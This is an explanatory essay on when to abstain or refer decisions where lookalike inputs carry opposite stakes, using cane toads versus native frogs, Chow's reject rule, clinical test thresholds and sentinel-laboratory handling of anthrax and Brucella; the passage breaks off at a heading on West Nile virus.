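# When a deployed system should abstain because a lookalike input has opposite stakes

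## The choice to act, leave alone or refer

To abstain is to decline to classify or act on an input when one could have. Engineers have studied abstention since the 1950s, and doctors have their own version, mostly as a way to avoid classification errors. Abstention matters most when two kinds of input look alike but call for opposite treatment. A *lookalike* is an input that resembles another closely enough for the person or system deciding to mistake it for the other. Two lookalikes have *opposite stakes* when the right action for one is the wrong action for the other. Laboratory technicians, farm vets, and machines that classify images or drive cars all meet such pairs, as does an Australian householder who finds a warty brown amphibian on the lawn.

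The animal may be a cane toad, *Rhinella marina*, a large, poisonous species from the Americas that was introduced to Queensland in 1935 to control beetles in the sugar cane. It had reached Western Australia by 2009, according to *An Efficient Method for the Euthanasia of Cane Toads*. In the twenty years to 2011, Australian governments spent more than 17 million Australian dollars on research into limiting the damage but found no effective way to stop the spread. Community groups, some with public money, collect and kill toads by hand.

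In Australia, an animal that looks like a cane toad may be one of more than 240 species of native frog. *Eradicating cane toads in NSW outside their current range of distribution* (Goeth, 2014), a New South Wales manual for land managers, counts the native frogs that people kill by mistake among the harms that toads bring. Some of those frogs belong to threatened species. Killing a frog because you think it is a toad is a *false alarm*, which means treating the harmless type as the harmful one. Treating the harmful type as harmless is a *miss*. In early 2010 a resident of Caringbah, in southern Sydney, took an animal from her cat's mouth, thought it was a native frog and let it go. Within twenty seconds the cat was frothing and vomiting. She told a local paper that she would have kept hold of the animal if she had recognised it as a toad. The Frog and Tadpole Study Group reprinted the story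 in its *Newsletter no. 106* (2010).

### How often people are wrong

Somaweera, Somaweera and Shine (2010), in *Frogs under friendly fire*, tested how well members of the public could tell toads from native frogs. Error rates were 27 to 31 per cent for eggs and tadpoles, and 5 to 43 per cent for subadults and adults. People who lived where toads occur were more accurate than other Australians or people overseas. Awareness programmes and membership of a "toad-busting" group also helped. Shine's research team also took toads and frogs to shopping centres around Darwin and asked passers-by which was which. Errors reached about 30 per cent in some cases, according to the team's page for the public, Cane Toads in Oz's *Is it a cane toad or a native frog?*

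A test like this measures skill on a mix of animals that the researchers chose. The number of frogs killed in a real campaign also depends on the *base rate*, meaning how common the dangerous type is among the inputs that arrive. Suppose an observer misjudges 30 per cent of frogs and 30 per cent of toads. If half the animals are toads, 70 per cent of those the observer calls toads are toads. If one animal in a hundred is a toad, the figure drops to about 2 per cent, even though the observer is equally skilled, because the misjudged frogs far outnumber the correctly identified toads.

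Reports from the public roughly support this. After a "stop the toad" campaign in Sydney, a community group took 97 calls from people who said they had found cane toads. Five of them had, one had found a lizard, and the rest had found frogs. In Canberra, The Canberra Times' *This native frog is confusing Canberrans on the lookout for cane toads* counted 17 reports after a find in one suburb, all of them of the eastern banjo frog, a burrowing native of nearly the same size. Australian Geographic's *App helps separate frogs from cane toads* gives the state conservation department's estimate that up to two-thirds of reported toads in Western Australia were frogs. Callers were more accurate in Taren Point, an industrial area of Sydney where toads had started to turn up on freight from Queensland. A park ranger there told the same local paper in 2010 that 90 per cent of calls were accurate. The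 ranger was getting only about one call a week, so the figure cannot be based on many animals, but it makes sense that callers were mostly right where toads had actually arrived.

All these callers were amateurs who had looked at the animal and confidently concluded that it was a toad. In Sydney, which had almost no toads, about one in nineteen of them was right.

### What the public is supposed to do

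New South Wales guidance from 2011, which survives in PestSmart's *Identifying a cane toad* (2011), uses an animal's length to decide who should identify it. Anyone who finds a toad over 4 cm long should be able to identify it from a picture, but anyone who finds a smaller animal should refer it to a frog expert rather than look harder and then decide. Goeth warns against identifying adult toads by their size, which is compatible with this guidance because the 4 cm line isn't used to determine the species. For adults, Goeth requires all six features on a list that includes a bony ridge above the eyes, large poison glands and unwebbed hands. Several native frogs have some of these features, but none has all six.

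Sending the animal to an expert is an example of *escalating*, or referring, which means passing the decision to someone with better evidence, skill or authority. A person can abstain without referring. If someone is unsure and goes back indoors, the animal hops off just as it would if they had judged it a frog. If it was a toad, the harm is the same as if they had misidentified it. Doing nothing is in this sense an action, with consequences that depend on what the animal was. Abstaining improves on a guess only if something further happens to the case, usually a referral.

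The *holding action* is what a person does, or stops doing, while waiting for the answer to a referral. Australian organisations disagree about what it should be for a suspected cane toad. Watergum's *Cane toad or native frog?*, advice from a group that promotes toad control, tells people who are unsure to leave the animal where it is, send photographs, and neither kill it nor keep it captive. Hunter Landcare (2023), in a flyer for part of New South Wales, wants suspected toads "photographed, carefully contained and reported". The state's Department of Primary Industries, NSW DPI, gives different advice for different areas. Where toads are established, people need only be alert and prevent the animals from spreading. In the buffer zone beyond that area, people should photograph a suspected toad and handle it carefully.

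The difference is plausibly due to what happens if the animal escapes during the wait. In coastal Queensland, one more free toad changes nothing. South of the toads' range, it may be one of several that arrived on the same truck, and a female lays 8,000 to 35,000 eggs at a time, up to twice a year. At Taren Point, the local council's programme had to collect about 650 toads over some twenty months before the numbers fell. But containing the animal also carries a risk, because handling can spread chytrid fungus, which has devastated frog populations. Goeth therefore advises using fresh gloves for each animal and noting where it was found, so that a misidentified frog can be returned to the same spot. An answer can also come too late to be useful, because toad eggs hatch within one to three days, and after that nobody can simply lift them out of the pond.

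### The published rule

In papers from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow, a researcher in pattern recognition, worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. The 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gives the optimal rule for rejecting an input and relates the share of inputs rejected to the share the system gets wrong. Suppose there are two classes, and let p be the probability that the input belongs to the harmful one. Let any error carry a loss of 1, a correct answer a loss of 0 and a rejection a loss of c. If the classifier answers, it should pick the likelier class, and it will be wrong with a probability of p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. Rejecting is better when that probability exceeds c. So the classifier should answer "harmful" when p is above 1 − c, "harmless" when p is below c, and reject in between. If c is one half or more, it should always answer.

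Chow's version has a single cost of error. Killing a threatened frog and sparing a toad are hardly equal, and *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) extends the rule to unequal costs, on the condition that a rejection costs more than a correct answer and less than a mistake. Let a be the cost of destroying the harmless type, b the cost of sparing the harmful type, and c the cost of a referral. The three options then have these expected costs:

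- kill: (1 − p) × a
- spare: p × b
- refer: c

Referring beats sparing when p is greater than c/b, and it beats killing when p is less than 1 − c/a, so referral is the best choice when p lies between those values. Below that range it is better to spare the animal, and above it to kill it.

A doctor who suspects a disease faces a similar choice and can withhold treatment, treat at once, or order a test and follow the result. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two probabilities of disease that separate these options. The doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing threshold", treat without a test above the "test-treatment threshold", and test when the probability is between the two.

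*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study set in rural Burkina Faso, explains where the two thresholds come from. Without a test, there is a single probability of disease above which the doctor should treat. For malaria this threshold is low because the disease can kill a small child and the drugs are fairly cheap, so fever alone is reason enough to treat. A test replaces the single threshold with two, and is useful only when the probability of disease falls between them, where the result can change what the doctor does. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* gives the example of two HIV patients in Uganda who may have tuberculosis. For one of them, a negative result would lower the probability of disease enough to withhold treatment. The other's probability starts so high that the doctor should treat even after a negative result,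 and so should skip the test and begin treatment.

Pauker and Kassirer's account is more general than the three-line version above because it allows for a test that can be wrong and can itself do harm. The simple rule assumes that the referral returns the right answer, so that the only loss from referring is c. That is optimistic for small toads, because even professional biologists confuse toads and frogs below about 2 cm. Shine, as a student, used a whole roll of film on a beautiful little frog that turned out to be a baby cane toad.

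### The toad in numbers

For the Sydney calls, p = 5/97, or about 0.05. The losses in this example are invented, and only their proportions matter: a = 20 for killing a native frog, b = 5 for letting a toad go, and c = 0.2 for having an expert look at the animal. The expected loss is about 19 for killing, 0.26 for sparing and 0.2 for referring, so referring is narrowly the best choice. Referring is best whenever p is between 0.04 and 0.99, and the Sydney calls are just above the lower limit.

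If c rises to 0.3, the lower edge of the band moves up to 0.06. The Sydney calls then fall below the band, and the best policy is to leave the animal alone. Across all 97 calls, sparing every animal releases five toads, for a total loss of 25. Referring every animal gives a total loss of 19.4 when c is 0.2 and 29.1 when c is 0.3. Killing every animal gives a total loss of 1,840.

So if a referral takes slightly too much work, people are pushed towards ignoring reports rather than killing the animals, and the five toads get away. Referring a report avoids killing frogs, but ignoring it is just as safe for them and may take less work. Agriculture Victoria's *Native frog or exotic toad?* invites the public to check the animal against a list of features and, if still in doubt, email clear pictures. Both steps reduce the work needed to answer each real question.

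With the same invented penalties, the best choice changes with the base rate. The Western Australian row below uses a base rate of one third, the lowest share of toads consistent with the department's estimate.

| Source of reports | Share that were toads | Spare | Kill | Refer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0 of 17 | 0 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Sydney campaign | 5 of 97 | 0.26 | 19 | 0.2 |
| Western Australia | one third | 1.7 | 13.3 | 0.2 |
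| Taren Point | 90 per cent | 4.5 | 2 | 0.2 |

At Taren Point, where callers were nearly always right, a referral saves 1.8 compared with the next best option. In Sydney, where they were nearly always wrong, it saves 0.06. The saving is larger at Taren Point because it depends on the cost of the best guess, and there one guess in ten would kill a frog worth 20. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) makes the corresponding point for equal costs, that a human reviewer adds most at p = 0.5, where the machine's guess is no better than chance. With the toad costs, the peak moves to p = 0.8, where sparing and killing both cost 4, so an expert who charged more than 4 would never be worth consulting.

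The losses are as debatable as the probabilities. Somaweera and colleagues found no clear evidence that killing toads does any ecological good. If they are right about places where toads are already abundant, b is close to zero there. If b is 0.1, sparing an animal loses at most 0.1, so consulting an expert at 0.2 is never worthwhile, and killing makes sense only for someone more than 99.5 per cent sure that the animal is a toad. The case for a toad hotline is therefore strongest at the edge of the toads' range, where a single animal can still matter.

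The case for referring also depends, more than it seems to, on the expert being perfect. Suppose the expert never overlooks a toad but calls one frog in a hundred a toad, and the householder kills it on that advice. The expected cost of referring a Sydney call rises from 0.2 to about 0.39, and sparing is the better choice again. A 1 per cent error rate would be respectable for any specialist, but it has a large effect here because almost every animal the expert sees is a frog. Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the medical thresholds err in the other direction, making tests look less useful than they are. Their derivation treats a test as a plain yes or no with fixed error rates, but many tests return a graded result, which a doctor can read more or less strictly depending on how likely the disease was beforehand. Similarly, an expert who can reply "probably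 a frog, leave it" is more useful than one who has to name the species.

### When p is wrong

Everything so far assumes that p is known. Muric and Minton acknowledge that their framework does too. It assumes a perfect reviewer and a perfectly calibrated score, meaning that 95 per cent of the items scored at 0.95 belong to the class. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that Chow's rule needs exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

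An error in p matters only if it moves the estimate across a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with c = 0.2 in Chow's original version, it makes no difference whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, since both lie above 0.8. The Sydney estimate is less secure because it rests on only five toads in 97 calls. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share runs from about 2 to 11.5 per cent, which includes both the 0.04 and 0.06 thresholds. On these costs, the data are not enough to show whether referral was worthwhile at either price.

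Overconfidence does more damage than a small sample. Suppose a householder feels 99.5 per cent sure that the animal on the lawn is a toad. That is above the upper threshold of 0.99, so under the rule the householder kills it. The expected loss appears to be 0.1, half the loss from asking. If people who feel that sure are right only 70 per cent of the time, the real expected loss is 6, thirty times the loss from asking. The householder uses the same confidence estimate to decide whether to ask an expert, so overconfidence prevents the check that would have caught the mistake. Most people are sure they could tell a toad from a frog, as Cane Toads in Oz observes, and many of them can't. Underconfidence is less harmful because it sends easy cases to the expert, wasting c each time.

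Researchers have tried to improve the rule by changing its thresholds. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and reports better results on remote-sensing images with a separate threshold for each class. The 2018 study sets its thresholds from the classifier's measured error rates and caps the share of cases the classifier may reject. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) traces the development of Chow's idea in machine learning through selective classification and learning to defer. Conformal prediction is a related approach.

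The Australian advice avoids the problem by hardly using the finder's own p. The finder can measure whether an animal is under 4 cm and check a map to see whether toads live in the district, and neither check depends on how sure anyone feels. Somaweera and colleagues go further and would take the decision away from untrained people. They recommend collecting toads only in areas where toads are known to occur, with trained personnel on hand to identify every animal before anyone kills it.

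## Hospital laboratories that must rule out or refer

Hospital laboratories grow bacteria from patients' blood, wounds and lungs every day, and almost all of these bacteria are ordinary. A technologist identifies the organism and works out which antibiotics will kill it. Very occasionally, the organism is one that governments fear as a weapon, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax, which has relatives that live harmlessly in soil. The technologist should carry on if the organism is one of these relatives, but if it is anthrax, should stop work, protect everyone in the room and report it by phone.

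The people who make this choice have far more training than a householder with a toad, but even less experience of the dangerous type. *Testing for terror* (Check, 2001) describes how six American hospital laboratories coped with anthrax scares. One microbiologist interviewed, like most people in the profession, had never seen a case of anthrax.

### Three levels of laboratory

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) founded the Laboratory Response Network with the FBI and the Association of Public Health Laboratories (APHL). A CDC timeline says the network started in 1999 with 17 laboratories. CDC's *Laboratory Response Network for Biological Threats (LRN-B)* describes its current three levels. The lowest level consists of thousands of sentinel laboratories, most of them in hospitals or commercial testing companies. Together they form a *sentinel network*, a large group of dispersed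 observers, laboratories or devices that detect possible cases and pass them on without deciding what they are. About 120 *reference laboratories* form the next level and have the authority and equipment to confirm what a sentinel could not rule out. States, cities, the armed forces and veterinary, farming and food agencies run these. At the top level, a few national laboratories, including CDC's own and the Army's infectious disease institute, characterise strains in detail and do forensic work.

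APHL's *Definition of Sentinel Clinical Laboratories* (2018) sets out the duties of sentinel and reference laboratories. A sentinel laboratory must maintain the skills to exclude the listed organisms, prove its competence in a yearly exercise, and have staff who can legally pack and ship a dangerous specimen. The exercise organisers send out harmless or weakened strains that mimic the real agents, so technologists can practise for organisms they may never encounter. The reference laboratory must offer advice and confirmatory testing at any hour, train the sentinels, and check through drills or real events that they refer correctly. Round-the-clock advice makes referring less trouble, and the toad figures showed how easily a little extra trouble leads people to do nothing.

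Sentinel laboratories test specimens from patients. They must never test powders, letters, food or water for these agents unless the public health laboratory has approved it, and should send such samples straight to a reference laboratory.

An episode from 1998, before the network existed, suggests why. Susan Sharp ran the microbiology laboratory at a Miami hospital when somebody found an envelope of powder with a note claiming it was anthrax. She refused to test it, saying that was the state laboratory's job. Then the head of infectious diseases rang her at home to say that the FBI would not leave until somebody did something. She went back in, looked at the powder under a microscope and reported "no organism". She later told Check that she had never seen anthrax spores. Her answer may well have been right, but it was weak evidence because she didn't know what a positive result looked like.

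### A decision with one answer missing

*Rule out or refer* is the procedure that sentinel laboratories follow when they suspect a dangerous organism. The technologist runs a short series of simple tests in a fixed order. If the results exclude the dangerous organism, the technologist returns to routine identification. If not, the technologist stops testing, calls the reference laboratory and sends the organism there. Whatever the results, a sentinel laboratory may not report that it has found anthrax. Mofidi and Galicia (2025) give the wording for reporting suspected tularaemia or plague to the doctor in *Recognize, Rule-in, Rule-out, Refer*, a training course for laboratories in Orange County, California. The report says that the organism "cannot be ruled out" and that the laboratory has referred it.

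The toad rule allows killing, sparing or referring, but a sentinel laboratory can only rule out the dangerous organism or refer the sample. As under the toad rule, it should refer whenever p, the probability that the organism is dangerous, exceeds c/b, the loss from a referral divided by the loss from a miss. There is no upper threshold above which the laboratory may act alone.

Referral is worthwhile even when a technologist is nearly certain. The near-certainty of someone who has never handled the organism is weak evidence, and overconfidence was the most damaging error in the toad example. A false announcement of anthrax would also be extremely expensive. Even a correct one wouldn't make referral unnecessary, since investigators need the organism to compare it with others and trace its source.

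Ruling out an organism is therefore the only decision a sentinel laboratory can make that nobody reviews. A wrong referral wastes a courier trip and some hours of a specialist's time. A wrong exclusion returns the organism to routine work, and nobody looks again unless the patient gets worse. Most of the precautions in the guidelines concern how a laboratory may rule an organism out.

While they wait for the answer, staff do all further work inside a safety cabinet, which draws air away from the person using it. They seal and mark the cultures, store the organism securely, and keep records until they have transferred or destroyed what is left. The doctor can start treatment in the meantime, based on the finding "cannot be ruled out".

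### Florida, October 2001

The procedure had its first serious use three weeks after the attacks of 11 September. Early on 2 October, a 63-year-old man arrived at a hospital in Palm Beach County, Florida, and the emergency doctor thought he had bacterial meningitis. The hospital found bacteria in his spinal fluid and sent the specimen to its group's central laboratory. James Robb, the laboratory's medical director, had been drilling his staff on bioterrorism, and his colleagues thought he was crazy. Anne Beall, who managed the microbiology section, thought of anthrax as soon as she heard the description.

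Two of Beall's own test results fitted anthrax, but an expected third sign did not appear. She knew the sign could be missing even if the organism was anthrax, so she did not rule anthrax out and set up a repeat test. Without waiting for the result, she told the referring doctor that the laboratory had been unable to rule out anthrax, and told the state laboratory in Jacksonville that she was forwarding all the specimens. Robb was at a meeting in Wales, and nobody phoned him.

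*First Case of Bioterrorism-Related Inhalational Anthrax in the United States* (Traeger, Wiersma and colleagues, 2002) reports that the state laboratory confirmed anthrax on 4 October. Florida had recorded eight human cases in the twentieth century, the last in 1974. The laboratory procedure does not deserve all the credit, because news of the suspicion also travelled by a separate route. *Public Health in the Time of Bioterrorism* (Perkins, Popovic and Yeskey, 2002) credits the recognition of the case to Larry Bush, an infectious disease physician who promptly alerted the county health director.

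The patient died three days after admission, but the referral helped other people. Investigators traced the spores to mail at the newspaper company where he worked, identified a colleague already in hospital as a second case, and recommended antibiotics to 1,114 people who might have inhaled the spores. Genetic typing then showed that the organisms from the patient, the workplace and a post office were indistinguishable.

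The system failed to tell Robb's laboratory that its own specimen had tested positive, and the laboratory learned the result from the television news on the Friday. Sharp called this "totally inappropriate". Robb also complained that the FBI had frightened his staff out of talking even to each other. A sentinel laboratory that gets no results back cannot learn which of its suspicions were correct, and in this case the staff had also handled the organism.

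Florida asked its laboratories to send in any suspicious organisms of the same general type as the anthrax bacterium, and by the end of the year the state had received 293 to rule out anthrax. None was anthrax, but the true share among such referrals could still plausibly be as high as about 1 per cent. If it were one in a thousand, referring every one would be the better policy as long as missing a case did more than a thousand times as much harm as a referral. That was surely true of a disease that somebody was spreading by post.

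Reference laboratories can fall behind, though, when everyone refers samples at once. The network tested more than 125,000 samples between October and December 2001, according to CDC's *Examples of the Laboratory Response Network (LRN) in Action*, in an outbreak that infected 22 people and killed five. Public health laboratories fell behind, and some hospitals began testing powders and envelopes themselves, despite the rule. James Snyder's laboratory in Louisville, Kentucky, did so at the FBI's request. It took in about 255 specimens in three weeks and forwarded 18 suspicious organisms to the state laboratory, which ruled out anthrax in all of them, each in under 24 hours. Snyder thought most of the specimens had not needed testing, and he cut the workload by 80 per cent when he began accepting only the most credible ones. The sentinel rule depends on the reference laboratory having enough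 capacity, so in a panic somebody has to screen the samples that reach it. For smallpox, CDC also rations the tests.

### Why suspect organisms stay off the machines

Most laboratories now identify bacteria with test kits or mass spectrometers. The kits run a row of small chemical tests and look up the pattern of results in a database. The mass spectrometers fire a laser at a smear of bacteria and compare the resulting spectrum with a library. Both methods are fast and usually right, but the American Society for Microbiology's *Sentinel Level Clinical Laboratory Guidelines for Suspected Agents of Bioterrorism* (2024) forbid them for suspected anthrax, because they may misidentify the organism as a harmless relative and because preparing the sample can release live bacteria into the air.

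A better database would address only the misidentification. The exposure happens before the machine gives an answer, so even a perfect machine would be the wrong tool unless staff had first reliably killed the sample. Sentinel laboratories cannot test the databases or the killing methods themselves because they have no access to the dangerous organisms. Lee's *Safety and Accuracy of MALDI-TOF MS for Biothreat Agents* describes how eight state and city public health laboratories began a study in 2016 to test the manufacturers' databases and the killing methods for them.

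The best-documented misidentification involves *Brucella*, a group of bacteria that people catch from livestock, dogs and unpasteurised milk. Brucellosis is a serious fever that takes at least six weeks of antibiotics to treat, and laboratory staff catch it easily from cultures. The closest relatives of *Brucella* are soil bacteria, long known as *Ochrobactrum*, that rarely harm anyone except patients who are already ill.

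In February 2010 a vet at Texas A&M University put down a sick pet frog, and the laboratory grew bacteria from its liver and abdomen. A commercial kit identified the organism as *Ochrobactrum anthropi* with a probability of 99.9 per cent, though several of the kit's individual test results didn't fit (Soler-Lloréns, Quance and colleagues, 2016, *A Brucella spp. Isolate from a Pac-Man Frog (Ceratophrys ornata) Reveals Characteristics*). The staff considered *Brucella* and searched the medical literature for reports of it in frogs. They found none, so they stopped investigating, but froze the organism because the case was odd. Years later they repeated the search, and by then other groups had found *Brucella* in frogs. Genetic tests showed that theirs was *Brucella* too.

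A kit can report 99.9 per cent confidence in a wrong answer, even when its arithmetic is correct, if the true organism is missing from its database. A *confidence score*, the number a classifier attaches to its answer, is often a share. The software works out how well the sample fits each entry in the database and divides the total among them. As an invented example, suppose the database has only two entries, a harmless relative of the true organism and one other candidate, and both are equally likely at the start. One in a thousand samples of the relative would produce the observed pattern, compared with one in a million samples of the other candidate. Both fit badly, but the relative fits a thousand times better, so it gets 99.9 per cent. If the true organism were added as a third equally likely entry, and one in ten of its samples would produce the pattern, the relative's share would fall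 to about 1 per cent.

In 2010 nobody had described *Brucella* from a frog, so the kit's database was very unlikely to hold a good match, and the literature search had the same gap. The organism belonged to an *unknown class*, a type absent from the data used to build a classifier. Unknown classes also cause errors in software that identifies insects from photographs. A mass spectrometer whose database covered *Brucella* later identified the frog organism as *Brucella inopinata*, with a score of at least 99.99 per cent. Someone who saw only the two numbers could not have told which answer was right.

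This mistake isn't limited to cases involving exotic pets. *Delay in the diagnosis of Brucella abortus bacteremia in a nonendemic country* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) lists nine earlier reports in which a kit or machine misidentified *Brucella* from a human patient as *Ochrobactrum*. It adds a Korean case in which the machine misidentified *Brucella* as a different harmless organism, and also lists two errors in the opposite direction. Published case reports can't give an error rate, since nobody writes up correct identifications, but they show that the same mistake has recurred on several manufacturers' equipment over two decades.

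The gap in the libraries is partly deliberate. At least one manufacturer keeps its entries for potential weapons in a separate, security-relevant database, and export restrictions prevent many clinical laboratories, especially outside Europe, from getting it. Park and colleagues recommend a free alternative from CDC. The restricted database gives every kind of *Brucella* the name of a single species, which is good enough for a sentinel laboratory because the action is the same for all of them.

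### Seventeen people at an open bench

*Laboratory Exposures from an Unsuspected Case of Human Infection with Brucella canis* (Ahmed-Bentley, Roman and colleagues, 2021) describes a 70-year-old woman who came to an emergency department in British Columbia with chills and a headache. The doctors suspected a urinary infection and sent her home with antibiotics. One of her blood cultures turned positive three and a half days later. The first microscope result was hard to read, and the laboratory reported it wrongly. The mass spectrometer then failed to identify the organism, though its highest score was for *Ochrobactrum*.

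In effect the machine had abstained, which was the right response to an organism missing from its library. But the laboratory had no procedure for pausing work after a failed identification, and staff kept examining the cultures and preparing samples on an open bench. The next day a microbiologist looked at the results together, thought of *Brucella* and called the provincial reference laboratory, which confirmed it that evening. The national laboratory later identified the species as *Brucella canis*, which infects dogs. The patient had been helping to transport rescue dogs from Mexico and the United States.

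By then, 17 members of staff had had high-risk exposures. Nine had worked directly on the culture, and eight had been within five feet of someone who was working on it. One of them had a positive blood test three months later, despite three weeks of preventive antibiotics that began 12 days after the exposure. Nobody reported symptoms in six months of follow-up. The test was a veterinary kit whose accuracy in people is unknown, which weakens the positive result as evidence of infection. If the kit wrongly flagged one healthy person in 20, at least one false positive among 17 healthy people would be more likely than not.

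The exposures clearly happened, and they seem typical. Park and colleagues cite a review of New York laboratories from 2015 to 2017 that found exposure incidents in 10 of 11 confirmed brucellosis cases. In their own Korean case nobody was exposed, although one machine misidentified the organism and a second failed to identify it. The patient was a farmer whose cattle had had brucellosis, so his doctor suspected the disease from the start. Because of that suspicion, the technologist wore a mask and worked in a safety cabinet throughout.

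In countries where brucellosis is rare, most patients who have it don't arrive with such a helpful history. Sharp made the general point in 2001 that suspicion often arises only after the laboratory has handled the specimen. Rule out or refer begins with a suspicion, so it can't protect anyone who touches the culture before one arises.

The Canadian laboratory therefore began taking precautions earlier. *Brucella* grows slowly, so staff now treat any aerobic blood culture that turns positive late as possibly dangerous. They open it in a safety cabinet in full protective equipment, label the dishes with a warning, and have a senior colleague review the first results and direct the work. Like the 4 cm line for toads, the trigger is a plain measurement, so staff don't have to suspect *Brucella* to follow the rule. Most late cultures will presumably turn out to be harmless, but handling each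 one will still take a mask, a gown and some of a senior colleague's time. Ahmed-Bentley and colleagues don't report how often the new rule has applied, so the size of that burden is unclear.

The laboratory also installed the security-relevant database. When staff checked the original spectra against it, the match was the wrong species of *Brucella*, but it was still enough to raise the correct alarm. Technologists must now also consider *Brucella* whenever the machine's best match is *Ochrobactrum*, because the machine tends to misidentify *Brucella* that way.

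### An organism that the procedure did not cover

A written procedure, like a database, can have gaps. In the early 2000s, scientists investigating dead chimpanzees and gorillas in Côte d'Ivoire and Cameroon found a bacterium that causes a disease like anthrax. They named it *Bacillus cereus* biovar *anthracis*, which places it, at least by name, in a common and mostly mild species. CDC judged that it had the same potential as a weapon as anthrax, and on 14 October 2016 put it in the top tier of organisms whose possession the US government controls.

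Sentinel laboratories now had a legal reason to watch for an organism that their anthrax procedure was not designed to exclude. The American Society for Microbiology stated in a public notice that no rapid rule-out-or-refer procedure was available for it, because of the organism's characteristics and because scientists had so few strains to study. The society added that it, CDC and APHL were working on one.

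In the meantime, laboratories were to keep using the anthrax procedure for anthrax. Under the notice, if the procedure didn't settle what a suspect organism was, the laboratory was to find out whether it mattered clinically, including whether the patient had an illness like anthrax and where the patient had travelled. If the organism seemed significant, the laboratory was to consult its reference laboratory about whether to send it. The decision to refer these organisms therefore depended on a discussion between people who each held part of the evidence, rather than on a fixed test sequence.

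That was slower and less consistent than a flow chart, and two laboratories might have handled the same organism differently. It was tolerable because the base rate was so low. Even in 2024 nobody had described a human infection, although many people living near one national park in Côte d'Ivoire had antibodies that suggested contact. The alternative was to let technologists keep believing that "anthrax ruled out" covered everything resembling anthrax. The revised guideline of November 2024 covers both organisms by name and gives sentinel laboratories a procedure for them.

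### One name for opposite precautions

A name change caused the trouble with *Brucella*. In 2020, taxonomists who had compared more than a thousand bacterial genomes proposed moving all of *Ochrobactrum* into the genus *Brucella*. The soil bacterium *Ochrobactrum anthropi* became *Brucella anthropi*, and some identification machines began using the new name. Laboratory staff had treated the name *Brucella* as a signal to stop work for a century, but it now also covered organisms that need no special care.

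In *Pathogenicity and Its Implications in Taxonomy*, Moreno, Blasco and colleagues (2022) quote the taxonomists' case for combining *Brucella* and *Ochrobactrum* before arguing against it. The taxonomists say that the two groups together vary less in their genomes than many single genera do, that *Ochrobactrum* is also found in patients, and that gene content supports one combined group better than two separate ones. They also argue that a difference in danger is no reason to keep two genera apart, because other genera already hold species from different risk groups, such as *Yersinia*, which includes the plague bacterium.

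Moreno and colleagues answer that genome similarity can't settle the matter, because someone always has to choose where to draw the line. They want the genus to reflect how an organism lives. *Brucella* lives inside the cells of animals, while *Ochrobactrum* lives freely and has a much larger genome. Biologists keep *Shigella* apart from *Escherichia* on such grounds, even though the two are intermixed on the family tree. They also object that diagnosis, treatment and prevention are completely different for *Brucella* and *Ochrobactrum*, so a shared name puts patients, vets and laboratory staff at risk. Moreno and a larger group repeated the case in 2023 in *If You're Not Confused, You're Not Paying Attention*, urging microbiologists not to use the new names and complaining that the taxonomists consulted no experts on either organism.

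The biological dispute is partly about what a genus is for, and more data won't resolve that. The critics have a good point about safety, but it is narrower than they make it. The danger comes mainly from changing the meaning of a name that people already treated as a warning. The anthrax bacterium shares the genus *Bacillus* with harmless soil bacteria, and laboratories manage because nobody reads "*Bacillus*" on a report as a diagnosis, whereas people did read "*Brucella*" as one.

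The American Society for Microbiology warned that a doctor who has not heard of the change may treat a patient for brucellosis that the patient doesn't have, and that a laboratory may be unsure which handling and shipping rules apply. CDC at first accepted the false alarms. Its *Lab Update* (2022) told laboratories to use a safety cabinet when handling anything that a rapid system identifies as *Brucella*, and to refer anything presumptively identified as a *Brucella* species to the state laboratory.

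That advice had a useful side effect that the critics of the merger do not mention. For twenty years, the typical error had been to misidentify *Brucella* as *Ochrobactrum*. A machine that uses the new names can make the same error and still print "*Brucella*", which now leads to a referral.

| What is in the dish | Old names | New names, with CDC's 2022 advice |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless soil relative | "*Ochrobactrum*": routine work, correct | "*Brucella*": cabinet and referral, a false alarm |
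| Dangerous *Brucella* that the machine takes for the relative | "*Ochrobactrum*": routine work, a miss | "*Brucella*": cabinet and referral, correct |

Always referring would mean sending on every harmless relative, and these will far outnumber the dangerous ones in a country with little brucellosis. CDC's *Reclassification of Brucella Genus* (2022) therefore splits the enlarged genus by what the laboratory should do. Sentinel laboratories apply the usual rule-out tests. If the results point to the group that does not cause brucellosis, they report that to the doctor. If the results point to the group that does, they send the organism to a reference laboratory as a suspect. Mofidi and Galicia teach the same approach, including when the machine has already named one of the harmless species. If the tests can't separate the two groups, the laboratory refers the organism.

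The American Society for Microbiology (2025) included this division in its July 2025 guideline revision, using the label "brucellosis-causing *Brucella* species". The revision also moved sentinel laboratories from presumptive identification, in which they gave a provisional name, towards ruling organisms out.

In December 2024 the government took the dangerous species off the list of controlled organisms, effective January 2025. Mofidi and Galicia told their trainees that the risks were the same as before, that cases were still reportable, and that suspect samples should still go to a reference laboratory.

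Both sets of names remain valid under the rules of bacterial naming, so neither side has had to adopt the other's. *A new member of the novel, non-core Brucella clade* (Ufermann, Hofreuter and colleagues, December 2025) still called the merger "highly controversial" and reported that automated systems frequently confuse the unusual *Brucella* of frogs with *Ochrobactrum*. Closely related strains had already caused illness in people, including recent cases in Australia. Laboratories were still using both names at the start of 2026, and the name on a report can depend on which database the machine is running.

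## West Nile virus taken for St. Louis encephalitis in New York in 1999

A wrong name on a laboratory report does harm if somebody acts on it and would have acted differently on the right one. For 24 days in September 1999, health officials in New York City mistook West Nile virus for St. Louis encephalitis, another virus spread by mosquitoes. St. Louis encephalitis was familiar in the United States, but nobody had ever found West Nile in the Western Hemisphere. Officials eventually confirmed 62 cases of West Nile, seven of them fatal. But the city spent those 24 days killing mosquitoes, which was the right response to either virus.

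### A cluster in Queens

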